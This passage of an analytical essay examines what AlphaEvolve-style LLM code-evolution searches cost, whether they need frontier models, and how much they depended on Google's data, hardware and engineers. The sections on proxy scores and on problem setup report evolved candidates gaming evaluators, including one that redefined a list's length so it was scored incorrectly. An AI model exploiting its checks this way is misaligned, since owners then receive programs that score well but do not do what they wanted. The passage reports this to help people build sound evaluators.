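Neither of these models produced the logged runs, and a model that reasons at greater length would use more output tokens. More than half of the output tokens in the 121 runs were reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. The calculation also ignores the large discount that developers give for input that repeats an earlier prompt, which would lower the cost. DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters, so its low price doesn't mean that it runs on a small computer, even though CometAPI, which sells access to models, lists it as open-weight.

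Two independent measurements support the token counts and the scale of the prices. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, logged 600 runs and found that OpenEvolve, an open-source framework modeled on AlphaEvolve, used about 23,000 tokens per candidate. That is 2.3 million per hundred candidates, compared with about 2.2 million in the typical run above. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a 100-iteration run at $6 to $11, at August 2026 prices. Its appendix concludes that the main constraint on such work is the variation from run to run, not the cost of discovery.

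That variation makes the price of a single run misleading, as it did for FunSearch. Oved and colleagues ran each combination of framework and task 40 times, with 200 iterations per run, and used an average of 194 million tokens per set of 40 runs. Depending on the mix of input and output, those tokens would cost $29 to $116 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and about $1,550 to $7,760 with Claude Fable 5.2. A small company could afford either, but it would have reason to hesitate before repeating the experiment with the frontier model.

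### How much of the budget is necessary

Published budgets show how much computing a search used, but a search using less might have done nearly as well. Oved and colleagues tested this by comparing evolution with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description without seeing earlier attempts. Each sample uses about a sixth as many tokens as a candidate in an evolutionary search because its prompt is shorter. Earlier comparisons usually gave both methods the same number of programs, so evolution got about six times as many tokens.

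When both methods had the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of framework and task. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps improving the results on this problem, while a fresh attempt is almost as good on the others.

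The comparison may understate evolution's advantage because it stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when sampling had almost leveled off but evolution was still improving. FunSearch's much longer search for admissible sets also did far worse without evolution, even after more than two million programs. A long search may therefore be worth the extra computing on a hard problem, but a team can't assume so in advance.

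Pelleriti and colleagues also found waste within the evolutionary runs. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to ones deleted earlier in the same lineage. The researchers then took programs from partway through mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method with one model query and 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the full run's best score. Conventional tuning could therefore have produced most of the later gains in those runs with fewer model queries.

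Making fewer model queries doesn't always shorten a search, since evaluating candidates can take most of the time. *Directing to Diversify* (2026), which compares several frameworks for evolving heuristics, found that running the candidates took longer than querying the model. A slow candidate can also be hard to identify from a few quick tests. One program evolved for *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* typically took 4.8 seconds on a test grid but needed more than ten minutes on 19 of 150 grids, which raised its average to 189 seconds.

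A team can reduce the number of formal evaluations by letting the model write and run its own experiments on a program before submitting it to the evaluator. Peng and colleagues built a system that does this, and it matched OpenEvolve's final quality with far fewer formal evaluations and a similar amount of querying. The method helps most when each evaluation needs a lot of computing, although the model's experiments need some too.

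### What Google has not published

Novikov and colleagues don't report the number of candidates or the computing time per evaluation for the scheduling rule or the Gemini kernel. They also don't say how many runs each result took, or how many infrastructure searches found nothing useful. In May 2025, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve needed less computing than AlphaTensor, the company's earlier system for finding matrix-multiplication algorithms, but was still too resource-intensive to offer free on DeepMind's servers (Gibney, 2025, *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*). Because a free service would have to run searches for thousands of people, his remark tells us little about how much computing one search uses.

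The model queries probably cost a modest amount. If each search needed 1,000 to 10,000 candidates, the queries would have cost about $840 to $8,400 per search at the average cost per candidate in Li and colleagues' run. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, because Google used earlier models and different prompts, and may have repeated the searches. Even if the queries cost ten times this estimate, the total would be less than $100,000 per search.

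The computing used for evaluation is much harder to estimate. The kernel search took days and timed its candidates on real TPUs, but Google hasn't said how many TPUs it used. Five days would be 1,200 chip-hours on 10 chips and 120,000 on 1,000 chips. No duration has been reported for the scheduling-rule search, and the time a simulator needs depends on how much of the fleet's history it replays.

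Even a very large search could have been worthwhile for Google in either case. If the scheduling search had used 100,000 machine-hours, the higher figure worked out earlier, a rule that recovers 0.7% of capacity on a hypothetical fleet of one million machines would free 7,000 machine-hours every hour and make up for the search in about 14 hours. With 1,000 machines, that would take about 20 months, and the owner would need a smaller search or an evaluator that uses less computing to make it worthwhile.

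## Does the search need a frontier model?

Cheap queries don't help outsiders much if only the strongest models can write the winning programs. In most tests that change only the model, a stronger one reaches a given score in fewer attempts. Weaker models can often catch up by making more attempts, but on some problems they never reach the best results.

### FunSearch with and without a language model

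The FunSearch team compared three ways of proposing programs for its admissible-set problem, where the complete set has 3,003 vectors. Two used language models, Google's Codey and the open-weight StarCoder. The third changed programs at random, without a language model.

Codey succeeded in two of five runs and StarCoder in none of five, which is weak evidence that Codey was the better model. If the two models were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would be Codey's about 22% of the time. StarCoder also found sets large enough to beat the previous lower bound on the cap set capacity, so a team with only the open-weight model could still have set a record.

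Random changes did much worse than a language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote rules that inserted, deleted or altered single operations in a program. They tuned these rules while looking at FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding cases that the rules couldn't handle. After more than 50 million programs, every random search had leveled off at least 240 vectors short of the complete set. The search therefore needed a language model, but a small open-weight model from 2023 was enough for a new result.

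### Why AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models

AlphaEvolve normally uses a mix of Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. Novikov and colleagues replaced the mix with a single small model in a search for faster matrix multiplication and got worse results with the same amount of computing. They show the difference only as a curve and don't name the small model. The test also removed the variety that comes from using two models, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to model strength.

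The same paper reports that FunSearch got no benefit from larger models. The two findings are compatible because the systems require different work from their models. FunSearch's short functions and bare prompts gave a model little chance to use a wide knowledge of mathematics. FunSearch also drew millions of samples, so the evaluator could discard many poor ones and still find a few improvements.

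In AlphaEvolve's much longer files, a change in one place must fit the code elsewhere. One of the system's prompts includes an instruction to add any new configuration variable the model refers to. A stronger model can also make better use of the background material in the prompts, and each sample matters more because AlphaEvolve uses far fewer of them.

Other results from the matrix-multiplication test fit this explanation. AlphaEvolve also did worse when the researchers removed the background material from the prompts, and when they let it change only the loss function. But they didn't test the explanation directly by comparing small and large models on both short and long programs.

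### Twice the calls at a fraction of the price

A weaker model can cost less overall even if it needs more attempts. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. They ran 50 experiments with the cheaper model and 20 with the stronger one on their inequality problem, and the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls.

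If both models used similar numbers of tokens per call, the cheap model's queries cost between

2/30 ≈ 7% and 2/15 ≈ 13%

of what the strong model's queries cost, so they were 7.5 to 15 times cheaper in total. This is how the researchers could beat the published bound for a few dollars. The cheap model would have lost its advantage only if it had needed 15 to 30 times as many calls.

Twice as many calls also means twice as many candidates to evaluate. Let *q* be the price of a query to the strong model, *q*′ the price of a query to the cheap one, and *e* the cost of evaluating one candidate. The cheap model saves money overall when

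2(*q*′ + *e*) < *q* + *e*, or *e* < *q* − 2*q*′

With these prices, the limit on *e* is 87% to 93% of the price of one strong query. Suppose a strong query costs 84 cents, the average per candidate in Li and colleagues' game-playing search, and an accelerator costs $2 an hour. The cheap model then saves money if an evaluation takes less than about 22 to 24 minutes on one accelerator. If evaluations take longer, the strong model is cheaper because it wastes fewer of them.

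A company that tests candidates on expensive hardware may therefore have good reason to use a frontier model even if a weaker one could find the same program. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) makes a similar point about a search framework that relies mostly on small models. The framework works well when evaluations are quick, but is less attractive when each one takes hours, as when it involves training a model.

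For harder problems, the ratio of calls in Georgiev and colleagues' experiments tended to be larger than two. One of these problems was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite space such that, for every point in the space, some line through it lies inside the set, except possibly for the point itself. The cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions or reach the best results, so its low price per call didn't help.

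### Open-weight models in the same loop

Those experiments used unnamed models. *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (Ono Filho, 2026) ran named models through the same small FunSearch-style loop. The main problem was to find a probability distribution that maximizes the chance that, in four independent draws, the first three add up to less than twice the fourth. The candidate programs built distributions on a grid of whole numbers, and a finer grid allows slightly higher scores.

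| Model | Where it ran | Best score, grid of 5,000 | Best score, grid of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, open-weight | laptop | 0.3816 | 0.3561 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, open-weight | rented H100 accelerator | 0.3876 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5, proprietary | cloud service | 0.3872 | 0.3897 |

AlphaEvolve's published score is 0.3890, and the best known value, found by mathematicians, is about 0.4007. On the coarser grid, the newer Qwen model, with only 27 billion parameters, matched Claude after 600 candidates. It had a higher limit on answer length than the other two models, which may have helped.

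The tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Each score comes from a single run, and the grid limits how high a score can go, so two models of different strength can both end up close to that limit. Distributions that Ono Filho wrote by hand, following the best known construction, reached only 0.3850 on the coarser grid.

The models differed more in how quickly they reached good scores. Claude beat the older Qwen model's best score with roughly a twentieth as many candidates. The newer Qwen's first batch reached only 0.351, similar to the older Qwen's, so most of the newer Qwen's final score came from the search. Claude's first batch was much closer to its final score.

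Claude needed no search on a second problem, about the distances between 16 points in a plane. Its first batch of programs, written before any feedback, included one that slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published value. This could be skill or memory, since the problem and the methods for solving it are public. The older Qwen model ran on a laptop with 120 candidates per run. In its best configurations, it closed about 99% of the gap between the starting program and the record.

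Needing 20 times as many candidates can cancel out a cheap model's lower price. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) cites an estimate that capable open models cost 5 to 15 times less than proprietary frontier models. At those prices, a frontier model that needs 20 times fewer candidates is cheaper overall if the number of tokens per candidate is similar. But the price gap can be much wider, as with the roughly 60-fold difference between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Fable 5.2 in the typical run priced earlier. And for a team that already owns a suitable laptop, running a local model mostly takes electricity and time.

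#### Refining a program step by step

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how well it will search. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in the same search loop on eight tasks. On each task, every model started from the same population and had two runs of 300 candidates. They also measured how well each model did without a search, taking the best of 12 separate attempts.

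Models that did well without a search generally finished higher, but models with nearly the same starting score often had very different final scores. The refinement rate was a better predictor. This is the share of a model's valid candidates that scored higher than the solutions in their prompts. In a statistical model that included this rate, ability without a search no longer had a clear effect on the final result.

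A high refinement rate comes close to describing a successful search, so it doesn't explain why some models search better than others. It is still useful because a team can measure it in a short trial before paying for a long run. Mistral-24B, an open-weight model, was one of the best values in the study, as no other model achieved a larger average improvement at a lower cost.

These results are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current models, because newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the models the study tested. Also, in half of the tasks, the search evolved travel routes or written prompts instead of code.

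### A few queries to a strong model

A search can use different models for different queries. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper models occasionally. They suggest that the cheaper models' ideas are worse on average but add variety.

But variety seems to help only if the second model's ideas are good enough to build on. Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of a good refiner's candidates with ones from a model that did about as well without a search but had a lower refinement rate. As the share grew, results got steadily worse on a 60-city route and on bin packing. The effect was weaker and less consistent on a prompt-writing task.

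LEVI, Tanveer's framework, gives the two kinds of model different jobs. The open-weight Qwen3-30B makes about 90% of the changes, mostly small edits to one program. Gemini 3 Flash makes the rest: it is given several good but dissimilar programs and tries to write one that works differently from all of them. Tanveer then compared LEVI with and without Gemini, giving both versions the same $0.50 for queries and three runs each.

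| Task | Qwen with some Gemini | Qwen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions to avoid conflicts | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| Spreading parts of an AI model evenly over GPUs | 63.9 | 57.2 |

Qwen alone did slightly better at ordering transactions, where nearly all good programs used the same basic approach and only needed refining. On the GPU task, it got stuck on programs that all had the same structure, while the version with Gemini found other approaches. On a third task, running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice, both versions ended with similar scores, but the one with Gemini reached them sooner.

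The strong model may be needed even less often than that. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses Qwen3-30B to write most of the programs and calls GPT-5 at fixed intervals. GPT-5 combines ideas from several good programs if the search is going well, and makes a targeted repair or proposes a new approach if the search has stalled. The researchers compared several ways of dividing 500 calls between the two models and averaged three runs of each. Higher scores are better.

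| Method | Calls to GPT-5 | Circle packing | Heilbronn triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 0% | 2.265 | 0.015 |
| Random choice of model at each call | 49.9% | 2.500 | 0.023 |
| RelayEvolve, which switches from Qwen to GPT-5 | 89.0% | 2.521 | 0.029 |
| LEVI | 3.2% | 2.544 | 0.031 |
| SpecEvo | 2.4% | 2.602 | 0.033 |

On these two geometry problems, Qwen alone was clearly the weakest. But the systems that called GPT-5 least often did better than those that used it for at least half of their calls. SpecEvo used GPT-5 for only about 12 of its 500 calls. The rest of its advantage came from how it organized the search, since the three named systems differ in more than their choice of model.

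The pattern doesn't hold on a signal-processing problem. Qwen alone averaged 0.673 there, slightly better than a random mix of the two models and well ahead of LEVI. The best method switched to GPT-5 halfway through and averaged 0.725, although its scores varied a lot from run to run.

In a separate test, Ha and colleagues removed GPT-5's interventions from SpecEvo. The average score fell by 2% on packing circles into a rectangle and by 9% on the Heilbronn triangle problem. Removing Qwen's notes on earlier successes and failures lowered the scores by similar amounts, 4% and 6%. Using a weak model's past attempts well can therefore matter as much as occasional help from a strong model.

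The strong model can also be open-weight. When Ha and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight model, SpecEvo remained competitive, while several rival systems did noticeably worse.

An outside team that needs a frontier model for only a dozen queries is in a very different position from one that needs it for the whole search. Almost any team can afford 12 calls, as long as the developer sells access.

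### Evo-Bench: nine models on one improvement task

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison of 2026 models on a related task, improving an AI agent's harness. A harness is the software that contains the agent's instructions and tools and controls how it works through a task. The study gave nine models the same simple harness and asked each to improve it over up to 20 rounds. The agent always ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so any gain came from the new harness.

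The models could test their changes on 160 tasks. The final scores come from 448 other tasks in web research, office work and general computer use. The original harness scored 29.7, and a combination of harnesses built by human engineers scored 47.5. The table includes Huang and colleagues' approximate query costs for four of the models, at July 2026 prices.

| Model improving the harness | Final score | Gain | Query cost |
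|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3 | 16.6 | over $500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8 | 16.1 | |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.5 | 13.8 | under $40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 41.5 | 11.8 | under $40 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.4 | 11.7 | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39.4 | 9.7 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 9.4 | under $1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.7 | 9.0 | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.9 | 6.2 | |

GLM-5.2 achieved 83% of the top model's gain for less than 8% of the cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved 57% for less than 0.2%. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough for a single data-center accelerator, did about as well as the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had only one run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

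GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive model, also ran the longest. It used all 20 rounds, while Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped after 15, having used only about 200 of the 1,000 steps allowed. Part of the gap may therefore come from its longer run. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 got better results with larger budgets.

Most of the gains were in web research, where the original harness had no search tools, so a model could improve it greatly by adding some. In office work, no model gained more than 3.3 points. A weaker model can evidently make an obvious improvement, but this is less evidence that it can improve code that experts have already optimized.

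Evo-Bench also differs from code evolution in that one agent keeps revising a single harness, without a database of competing programs to draw on. The benchmark measures how well a model uses test results to improve software, which is only part of what AlphaEvolve does.

### Gemini 2.0 and newer open-weight models

AlphaEvolve's results may not need a frontier model now, even if they did when Google produced them. The models in the 2025 white paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, are almost two years old. The data-center scheduling rule predates both models, the first of which Google released in December 2024, so the search for it almost certainly used a weaker model. The rule is also a single short function, the kind of program for which FunSearch got no benefit from larger models.

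None of the experiments above runs Gemini 2.0 and a newer open-weight model in the same loop, which would be the most direct comparison. Some do compare results on the same problem. In Ono Filho's test, Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.3876 with 600 candidates, just short of AlphaEvolve's 0.3890.

Circle packing, another point of comparison, is the task of fitting a given number of circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash as the models AlphaEvolve used for its two sets of published packings. For 26 circles, AlphaEvolve first reached a sum of 2.635862 and later 2.635983. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, matched the best known packings for 26 and 32 circles.

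However, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* keeps training the model during the search, which AlphaEvolve doesn't do. The result therefore shows that a small open-weight model can reach the same packings with a different method, but not that Qwen3-8B is as capable as Gemini 2.0. CodeEvolve, an open-source framework, has also tackled some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems with Qwen models.

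These comparisons make it likely that a team could now reach many of AlphaEvolve's 2025 results without a proprietary model. They are weaker evidence that a team could make such discoveries for the first time without one. A model trained after May 2025 may have AlphaEvolve's solutions, or discussions of them, in its training data. Even if it doesn't, its users know that a better answer exists and roughly how good it is.

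They also don't show that open-weight models can match what the best proprietary models find today. Claude Opus 5 needed far fewer candidates than the older Qwen model, and proprietary models have the two highest scores on Evo-Bench. As open-weight models improve, they can reproduce older results, but companies with stronger models can move on to harder problems.

No one has directly tested either claim on the optimizations that matter most to Google. Novikov and colleagues tested a smaller model only on matrix-multiplication algorithms. They don't report using one to repeat the search for the scheduling rule or the Gemini kernel.

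## How much depended on Google's own data, hardware and engineers?

Google now rents out AlphaEvolve's search loop, so customers can use much the same system as its own engineers. The service includes the language models, the program database, the software that builds the prompts and the logic that connects them, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer must design and build the evaluator. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius write that the customer also provides the starting program and can run the evaluator on any computer.

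Google's engineers had to supply the same things before AlphaEvolve could find the scheduling rule or the faster kernel. Outsiders can buy, rent or build substitutes for most of them, but these substitutes usually only help them improve their own systems.

| What Google supplied | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fleet simulator and past workloads | build a simulator from its own records, or use the few public ones |
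| Matrix shapes from real kernel users | record the shapes in its own training runs |
| TPUs to time candidates on | rent them, except chips still in development |
| Expert-written program to improve | start from its own code or open-source code |
| Engineers to check the results | hire them |
| Authority to deploy | deploy on its own systems, or persuade another owner |

### Workloads, matrix shapes and starting code

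A company that runs its own cluster can record which jobs arrive and what they need. Researchers without a cluster depend on published records, called traces. Google has released 31 days of Borg traces, about 2.4 terabytes when compressed. *Enhancing Cluster Scheduling in HPC* (2025), which describes them, warns that public cloud traces are scarce and often lack critical details. Microsoft's public trace covers 14 days of requests for virtual machines, which are rented shares of physical machines. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) points out that some of them were still running when the recording stopped. A simulator therefore has to assume when they ended.

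Such traces are good enough for developing a scheduling rule, but not for estimating what the rule would save on a particular fleet today. Google could make that estimate because it had recent records from all of its data centers.

The matrix shapes are easier to replace. They depend mainly on a model's dimensions and on how much text it processes at once, so any team that trains models can record its own. Outsiders don't know Gemini's shapes, but they would need them only to speed up Gemini.

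The starting program doesn't have to be good. Novikov and colleagues report that most of AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication algorithms grew from a simple one. Existing code matters more as the standard that a new program has to beat, so a company with less polished code than Google's may gain more from a similar search. Klarna, for example, reports in Google's announcement that AlphaEvolve doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines, but the announcement doesn't describe the old pipeline in any detail.

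Google's existing Borg software also helped, because it rules out unsuitable machines before the evolved function ranks the rest. An outsider whose scheduler mixes the two steps would have to separate them or write an evaluator that catches every bad placement.

### Homomorphic encryption: a search that needed TPUs

When the score is a running time, the evaluator needs the right chip, because the same code can be fast on one chip and slow on another. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-documented example. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a hospital could have a cloud company analyze patient records that the company can't read. But this takes roughly 100 to 100,000 times as much computing and memory as working on unencrypted data.

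The search started from well-optimized code in two TPU libraries, one for the encryption scheme TFHE and one for CKKS. The evaluator compiled each candidate and tested whether it gave correct results. For TFHE, it encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. For CKKS, it used a hidden set of test cases. It also checked that any change to the encryption settings kept the standard level of security. Candidates that passed got a score based on their running time on TPU v5e chips, and the team used 100 of these in parallel.

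Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the time for bootstrapping, a central operation in TFHE, from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two CKKS operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The bootstrapping gain came from three changes:

- Processing eight steps of a loop together, so that the chip could reuse parameters it had already loaded. This worked because the parameters, 3.51 MB in all, fit in the chip's fast memory.
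- Splitting a large block of data in two, so that the chip could load data while it was still computing.
- Deleting a conversion to 8-bit integers, which was slow and unnecessary because the existing number format could already hold the values. This saved the most time.

At least the first two changes depend on the chip's memory and on how its compiler schedules operations. Timing the candidates on an ordinary processor could have favored different programs.

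But an outsider can rent the same chips. Google Cloud has listed the v5e from $1.20 per chip-hour, so a day on 100 chips costs

100 × 24 × $1.20 = $2,880

before the cost of model queries and engineers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* also lists later generations for customers, including Trillium and Ironwood. Google keeps an advantage with chips that it hasn't released. One aim of the Gemini kernel work was to speed up kernel design for emerging hardware, which Google's engineers can presumably test before customers can.

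The evaluator doesn't have to run on Google's hardware. Oak Ridge National Laboratory compiled and timed AlphaEvolve's candidates on the AMD accelerators in its Frontier supercomputer. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes how customers without enough machines can run each evaluation as a separate job on rented ones.

Running the evaluator locally also keeps test data private. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) presents this as an advantage for companies with code they can't share. The protection is only partial, because customers still send Google the parts of the program they want to improve.

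### Checking and deploying the result

The encryption code goes through elaborate tests, but a programmer still reviews the best program before adding it to the library. Gorantala and colleagues write that software could in principle check that the old and new programs do the same thing, but they call this an unsolved research problem. Google's experts also checked the FlashAttention code and the TPU circuit by hand. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools and uses AlphaEvolve as a customer, engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. Other companies can hire people with these skills, but their time may cost far more than the search.

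Authority to deploy is harder to get. Only Google can put a new rule into Borg, and only an organization with a fleet can measure what a rule saves on live machines. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists both simulation and production for AlphaEvolve's scheduling work, but only simulation for ADRS and *Let the Barbarians In*, two projects from the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley programs may be just as good, but their savings on a real fleet are unknown.

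### When a higher score means a worse program

A search maximizes the evaluator's score, which may differ from what the owner wants. Small gains require a particularly accurate evaluator. The scheduling rule, for example, recovered 0.7% of Google's capacity, so a simulator that misjudged rules by 2% in either direction could easily rank a worse rule above it.

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) measured how badly a stand-in score can mislead a search. The task was to write a program that finds motifs, short DNA patterns where particular proteins attach. During the searches, an evaluator scored programs on artificial data for 15 proteins. Smith later tested programs from different stages of the searches on real DNA for 53 proteins, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

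Smith ran three open-source frameworks for code evolution. Good programs from partway through their runs scored about 0.85 to 0.86 on real DNA, but final programs that had reached about 1.0 on the artificial data scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on real DNA or found no motifs. A single agent that kept revising one program had a similar problem. Three successive versions from one of its runs scored 0.816, 0.844 and then 0.699 on real DNA, although the last was the most optimized for the artificial data.

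This also happened without repeated revision. Smith had the model write 114 programs independently, with no feedback, and the one with the highest artificial score did badly on real DNA. Picking the top scorer from a larger batch gave worse results on average, because a larger batch was more likely to contain that program. A second collection had no such program, and larger batches helped.

The artificial data was still useful for much of the search because, up to a score of about 0.87, programs that did better on it generally did better on real DNA too. A team can therefore use a quick substitute for real data to discard weak programs, provided it tests the promising ones on real data before choosing one. Google took a similar precaution by testing the scheduling rule on recent workloads and the kernel heuristic on matrix shapes that the search hadn't used.

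In an earlier phase of the project, the search had gone 49 runs without an accepted improvement on another artificial benchmark. It advanced quickly after Smith switched to real data. But Smith also rewrote the prompt and restored feedback that the software had been deleting, so the faster progress can't be attributed to the new data alone.

These results come from one researcher, one model and one biological problem, and the size of the drop may be very different elsewhere. But they do show that outsiders need more than a plausible test. Google could compare its simulator with its live fleet, and found that the two agreed, but a team with only public traces can't make that comparison.

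### Learning what to ask for

People also have to turn a goal into a score that the search can improve step by step. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Google spent "many months" learning to do this for AlphaEvolve. A mathematically sound goal could still fail if the score gave the search no direction or if a candidate could get a high score by a trick.

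Google DeepMind built some of what these experts had learned into an assistant that drafts the problem description, the starting program and the evaluator. A second assistant looks for known loopholes. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe then used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One participant's records show a series of short runs, with changes to the setup between them, and then runs lasting several days.

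One user wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. The score initially gave no credit for near misses, so it didn't show the search whether a new attempt was an improvement. The user proposed partial credit for cutting most of the edges. A member of the AlphaEvolve team then suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that complete solutions would still rank first. In another experiment, a candidate defined its own type of list and changed what its length meant, which made the evaluator score it incorrectly. Such tricks were common even with the loophole checker, and one participant said it took "a lot of effort" to rule them out.

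The study suggests that Google can pass on much of its experience to outsiders. Some of the mathematicians rarely write code, yet the group found new results and published several papers. They had considerable help from a 45-minute introduction and a shared channel for messaging AlphaEvolve's developers. The study had no comparison group without that help, so it is unclear how well they would have done alone. Engineers may find the work harder because they have to judge whether a simulator resembles real machines, whereas mathematicians can often check a construction exactly.

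### Who profits from an optimization

An outsider with a good evaluator may find an optimization as valuable as Google's in percentage terms but still save far less money. If *B* is what the owner spends each year on the computing that the optimization affects, and *g* is the share of it that the optimization saves, then

yearly savings = *g* × *B*

A search that costs *C* pays for itself within a year if *B* is at least *C*/*g*. At the scheduling rule's gain of 0.7%, a $20 search needs $20 / 0.007, or about $2,900, of yearly computing. A $1 million search needs about $143 million. The threshold falls quickly as the gain rises:

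| Total cost | 0.7% gain | 5% gain | 50% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,900 | $400 | $40 |
| $30,000 | $4.3 million | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| $1 million | $143 million | $20 million | $2 million |

The cost should include engineers' time as well as computing. The middle row could represent a day on 100 TPUs plus a month or two of an engineer's time. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on computing and a $20 search finds a way to cut that by 0.7%. The company saves $700 a year, which easily covers the search but pays for only a day or so of an engineer's work. If building the evaluator took an engineer a month, the project would lose money.

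For an organization with a small computing budget, large gains on poorly optimized code are therefore a much better target than a final 1% gain on a mature system. Klarna doubled the throughput of a training pipeline, which halves the computing needed for the same amount of training. With that improvement, an organization that spends $60,000 a year on such computing would recoup a $30,000 project in a year.

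The formula also assumes that the owner can use the freed capacity or stop paying for it. A company that rents computing by the hour can rent less. One that owns 100 machines would free the equivalent of 0.7 machines, which is worth little unless it was about to buy more. But the threshold is lower if the improvement lasts several years. At 0.7%, a $1 million search breaks even at about $48 million of yearly computing spending if the rule stays useful for three years.

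A person can find an optimization without owning the machines it runs on. If a student improves a widely used open-source library, the savings are spread over all its users. The total savings could be large even though the student receives almost none of them, and a company with a huge fleet of servers may benefit most.

### Copying a published result

Arguably, outsiders don't need to repeat Google's searches. The white paper gives the scheduling rule in a few lines of code, which a programmer could add to another scheduler in an afternoon. If companies publish their discoveries, everyone can benefit from one expensive search at almost no extra cost.

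That works only once a company chooses to publish a result. The white paper doesn't show the tile-size heuristic for Gemini's kernel, and Google had used the scheduling rule for more than a year before announcing it.

A published rule may also fit other systems poorly. Novikov and colleagues describe the scheduling rule as "tailored to Google's workloads and capacity". It contains no tuned constants, but its form suits a fleet where jobs and machines differ in their balance of processor and memory. Suppose instead that every job needs 4 GB of memory per core, and every machine has 4 GB free per free core. A job then always takes equal shares of both, so *m* = *c* and the rule becomes

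score = −(*c* + *c* + 1 + 1) = −2*c* − 2

The highest score now goes to the machine with the most room, where the job takes the smallest share. This packing rule is known as worst fit. In the benchmark by Sim and colleagues, worst fit didn't come first on any of the 12 collections of problems. Items in that benchmark never leave their bins, whereas data center jobs finish, so the result only suggests that the rule may do poorly in a data center. The rule also accounts for only processors and memory, so it could be a poor choice where accelerators, storage or network capacity run out first.

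The best policy can change even within one kind of system. *Autopoiesis* (2026) compared two ways of scheduling language-model queries on a mixed cluster of GPUs, using workloads from a Swiss AI center. When demand changed quickly, a simple method that chose schedules fast finished in 732 seconds, while a method that chose more slowly, using exact optimization, took 791. When demand was stable, the exact method performed better.

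Some published rules transfer well. FunSearch's rule for bins of capacity 150 came second overall, behind best fit, among the ten rules that Sim and colleagues tested, but nobody could have known that without running the tests. An organization that copies a published rule avoids the original search but still needs a trustworthy evaluator to find out whether the rule helps. It can also use that evaluator to run a search on its own workloads, with the published rule as the starting program.

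## Have open systems matched the mathematical results?

Outsiders lack Google's fleet records, but they can repeat AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches because the problems, the scores and much of the code that checks solutions are public. Open systems have matched or beaten AlphaEvolve on several problems whose solution is a short list of numbers. They have done less well on problems with much larger solutions, although an open-weight model has beaten AlphaEvolve on two.

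### Packing 26 circles in a square

The most popular test is circle packing, with 26 circles and a square whose sides have length 1. A solution consists of 78 numbers: a center (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and a radius *r*ᵢ for each circle. In the notation of Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, the task is to maximize *r*₁ + … + *r*₂₆ while meeting these conditions:

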